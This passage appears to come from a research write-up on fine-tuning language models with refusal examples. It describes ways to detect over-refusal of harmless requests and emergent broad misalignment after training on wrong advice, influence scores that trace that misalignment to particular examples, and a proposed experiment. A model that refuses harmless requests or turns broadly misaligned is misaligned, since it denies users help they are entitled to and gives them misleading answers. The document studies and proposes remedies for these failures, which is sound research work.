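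A serious problem with measuring KL divergence only on harmful requests is that it can miss a model that has started refusing harmless ones. Suppose two fine-tuned models refuse all 300 harmful requests in the same words, but one has also started saying "Sorry" to half of the harmless questions about balloons. Their KL divergence on the harmful requests would be identical, and only the balloon questions would reveal the difference. A developer should therefore measure KL divergence on harmless requests, maths problems and moral questions. Even then, a large value could come from harmless changes in wording.

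### Scores on a few retained abilities

Joshi and colleagues found that a few tests can replace many. Scores on most of the nine old abilities they tested rose and fell together across training runs. On the chemistry task, they tried all 84 possible sets of three abilities, and 23 of them led to the same choice of runs as the full nine. They chose one set, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful prompts. Using it on the tool-use and bar-exam tasks again led them to choose the same runs as all nine.

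They also cut the number of training runs per task from 21 to four. They started with small batches and a middle learning rate, then lowered the rate if old abilities fell by more than 2 points and raised it otherwise. This search found the best settings for two tasks, and on the bar exam it came within 2.7 points of the best combined score.

Of the measures that take little compute, this one has the best record for choosing training settings. But it can only detect damage to whatever rises and falls with the tested abilities, so a developer training on refusals would need to add harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, and some open moral questions, to the tests. Sheikh's experiments also showed that damage can stay hidden from the scores until the next round of training.

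### The gap between narrow and general solutions

A developer could train one model on the refusals alone and another with a penalty that keeps its answers to harmless requests unchanged. If the penalized model has a higher loss on the refusals, ordinary training will probably favour broader refusal. In Soligo and Turner's experiments, models returned to the general solution, which had the lower loss, once the penalty was removed.

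The gap might also suggest how many contrast examples to add. Suppose the broad solution's loss is lower by 0.02 nats per token. Over the 30,000 tokens in 300 refusals, that adds up to 600 nats, or about 866 bits. If the broad solution's loss is 10 bits higher on each harmless question with a helpful answer, 87 such examples would cancel its advantage. These numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the method on refusals.

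The developer has to make the comparison early in training, because after thirty passes both models may have memorized every refusal, and the gap would be close to zero whichever rule they had learned. The developer also can't use the gap to find an unexpected condition, such as Saxena's formatting instructions, without thinking to test for it.

### Which examples do the damage

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* examines individual examples rather than whole datasets. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and did the same with wrong advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 general questions ten times and had another model judge the answers. After training on all the career advice, about 45% of answers were misaligned.

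They then estimated how much each training example had contributed:

$$\text{influence}_m = -\nabla \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

Here φ measures misaligned behaviour, ∇ℓ<sub>m</sub> is the gradient of the loss on example *m*, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. An example has a large influence if giving it more weight in training would make the model more misaligned. Because *H* is too large to compute exactly, the researchers used an approximation. A simpler score, the angle between the gradients of φ and ℓ<sub>m</sub>, worked nearly as well.

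To check the scores, they retrained the model on selected examples, with twelve runs for each selection. Each selection was 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, which is close to the 300 refusals, and a single pass took fewer than 20 updates. One selection gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave only 20%, so the number of unique examples is a poor predictor by itself.

Some of the difference came from how well the models learned the task. Training on the least influential fifth of the data also lowered the rate of bad career advice, from about 95% to just under 80%, but this change was much smaller than the threefold difference in broad misalignment.

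In another test, one pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. The researchers then repeated those examples until the model had received as many updates as in training on the full set, which works out at roughly 100 passes. After this repetition, the most influential 1% produced much of the misalignment that the full set had caused, while the least influential 1% barely raised it. Whether many passes over a few examples spread a behaviour evidently depends on the examples.

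Simple features of the examples were poor substitutes for the influence scores. Training loss and length predicted almost nothing. A classifier that rates harmfulness did better, but it usually separated strong examples from weak ones less well than the influence scores did. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong. One was advice to a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scoring example was advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course.

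Scores from one model also transferred only partly to others. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models correlated mostly at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negatively for the other subjects. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using the model's own.

Influence scores require a model that has already failed, so they can't prevent the first failure. But a developer whose model refuses the balloon question could trace that refusal to particular training examples, rewrite or remove them, and retrain. Curt, absolute refusals might have the most influence, like the overconfident advice, though nobody has tested this.

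### Limiting unwanted spread

Selective generalization means training a model so that a useful skill carries over to new situations but a side effect doesn't. For example, if users in a maths dataset propose answers for the model to confirm, and every answer is correct, the model could learn the maths or learn to agree with whatever users say. What a model learns from refusals can be similarly ambiguous. The usual remedy is a small set of examples that show how the model should behave in other situations.

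How the developer uses that set matters. Mixing it into the training data trains the model to copy those answers, while a KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its own. In the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues, the KL penalty also reduced forgetting when applied to pretraining text from another model's corpus, but ordinary training on that text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning. They suggest that the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as the new task.

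Gradient projection works on the updates themselves. If *g* is the gradient for a refusal and *h* is the gradient for an answer the developer wants to protect, the training program uses

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, h$$

For *g* = (3, 4) and *h* = (1, 0), *g*′ is (0, 4). To a first approximation, a small step along *g*′ leaves the loss on the protected answer unchanged. Chen, Hao and colleagues instead project the updates for harmless look-alikes, removing the part that lies along the main refusal directions, and leave the refusal updates unchanged. Combined with a loss that separates harmful from harmless prompts internally, this reduced over-refusal by up to 14% relative to the next-best method, without reducing safety.

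All these methods depend on what the protected examples cover, and KL penalties and projection can't protect good behaviour that the starting model never had.

### A proposed experiment

The following design, meant to help choose among the four views, is the author's own proposal. Each run would make 9,000 updates, with one example per update and the same learning-rate schedule. Filler examples, short encyclopedia passages with no requests in them, would make up the difference when there are fewer refusals:

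| Run | Unique refusals | Passes | Filler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 9,000 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 10 | 6,000 |
| D | 3,000 | 1 | 6,000 |

Comparing A with B, and C with D, would show the effect of repeating refusals instead of using new ones. A and C would differ in the number of passes over the same 300 refusals, while B and D would differ in the number of unique refusals, each seen once. Both of these pairs would also differ in the amount of filler, so comparing them would require a filler-only run as a control.

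Two variants of Run C could each replace half of the filler, one with 3,000 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, and the other with the model's own earlier answers to maths, everyday and moral questions. Neither would change the number of updates or refusals.

The developer would vary saturation by repeating C and D on two saved copies of a small model, one from early in pretraining and one from very late, after giving both the same chat training. Long pretraining can also make a model fragile for other reasons, so the test should include a larger model with the same pretraining loss as the late copy. Repeating A and B at a fifth of the learning rate would test the large-update view.

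Each run would need at least three random seeds. The tests would cover maths, copying names from a document, harmless requests at several distances from the refused ones, and open moral questions with many answers to each. Readers who didn't know which model had written an answer would judge whether its position or reasoning had changed. The developer would also record the measures in this section during training and check which of them predicted the final results. The four views make different predictions:

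| View | Ability | Over-refusal | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Falls mainly in the saturated model | Changes little unless the model is saturated | Change mainly in the saturated model, perhaps before ability falls |
| Large updates | Falls with repeated or new refusals, but less at the lower learning rate or with replay | Rises less at the lower learning rate or with replay | Drift unless replay includes moral questions |
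| Simplest rule | Falls where the learned rule applies, such as "answer briefly" | Stays high until look-alikes rule out broad refusal | Change if the refusals fit a broader trait, such as excessive caution |
| Repetition is harmless | No worse in A than in B, or in C than in D | No worse with repeated refusals | No worse with repeated refusals |

Some results would fit more than one view. For example, if replay and look-alikes both reduced over-refusal, replay might have worked by ruling out a broad rule, since the model's earlier answers are also examples of not refusing. Replaying only text that contains no requests could test this. If that protected maths but left over-refusal high, large updates would better explain the lost maths, and the model learning the simplest rule would better explain the refusals.
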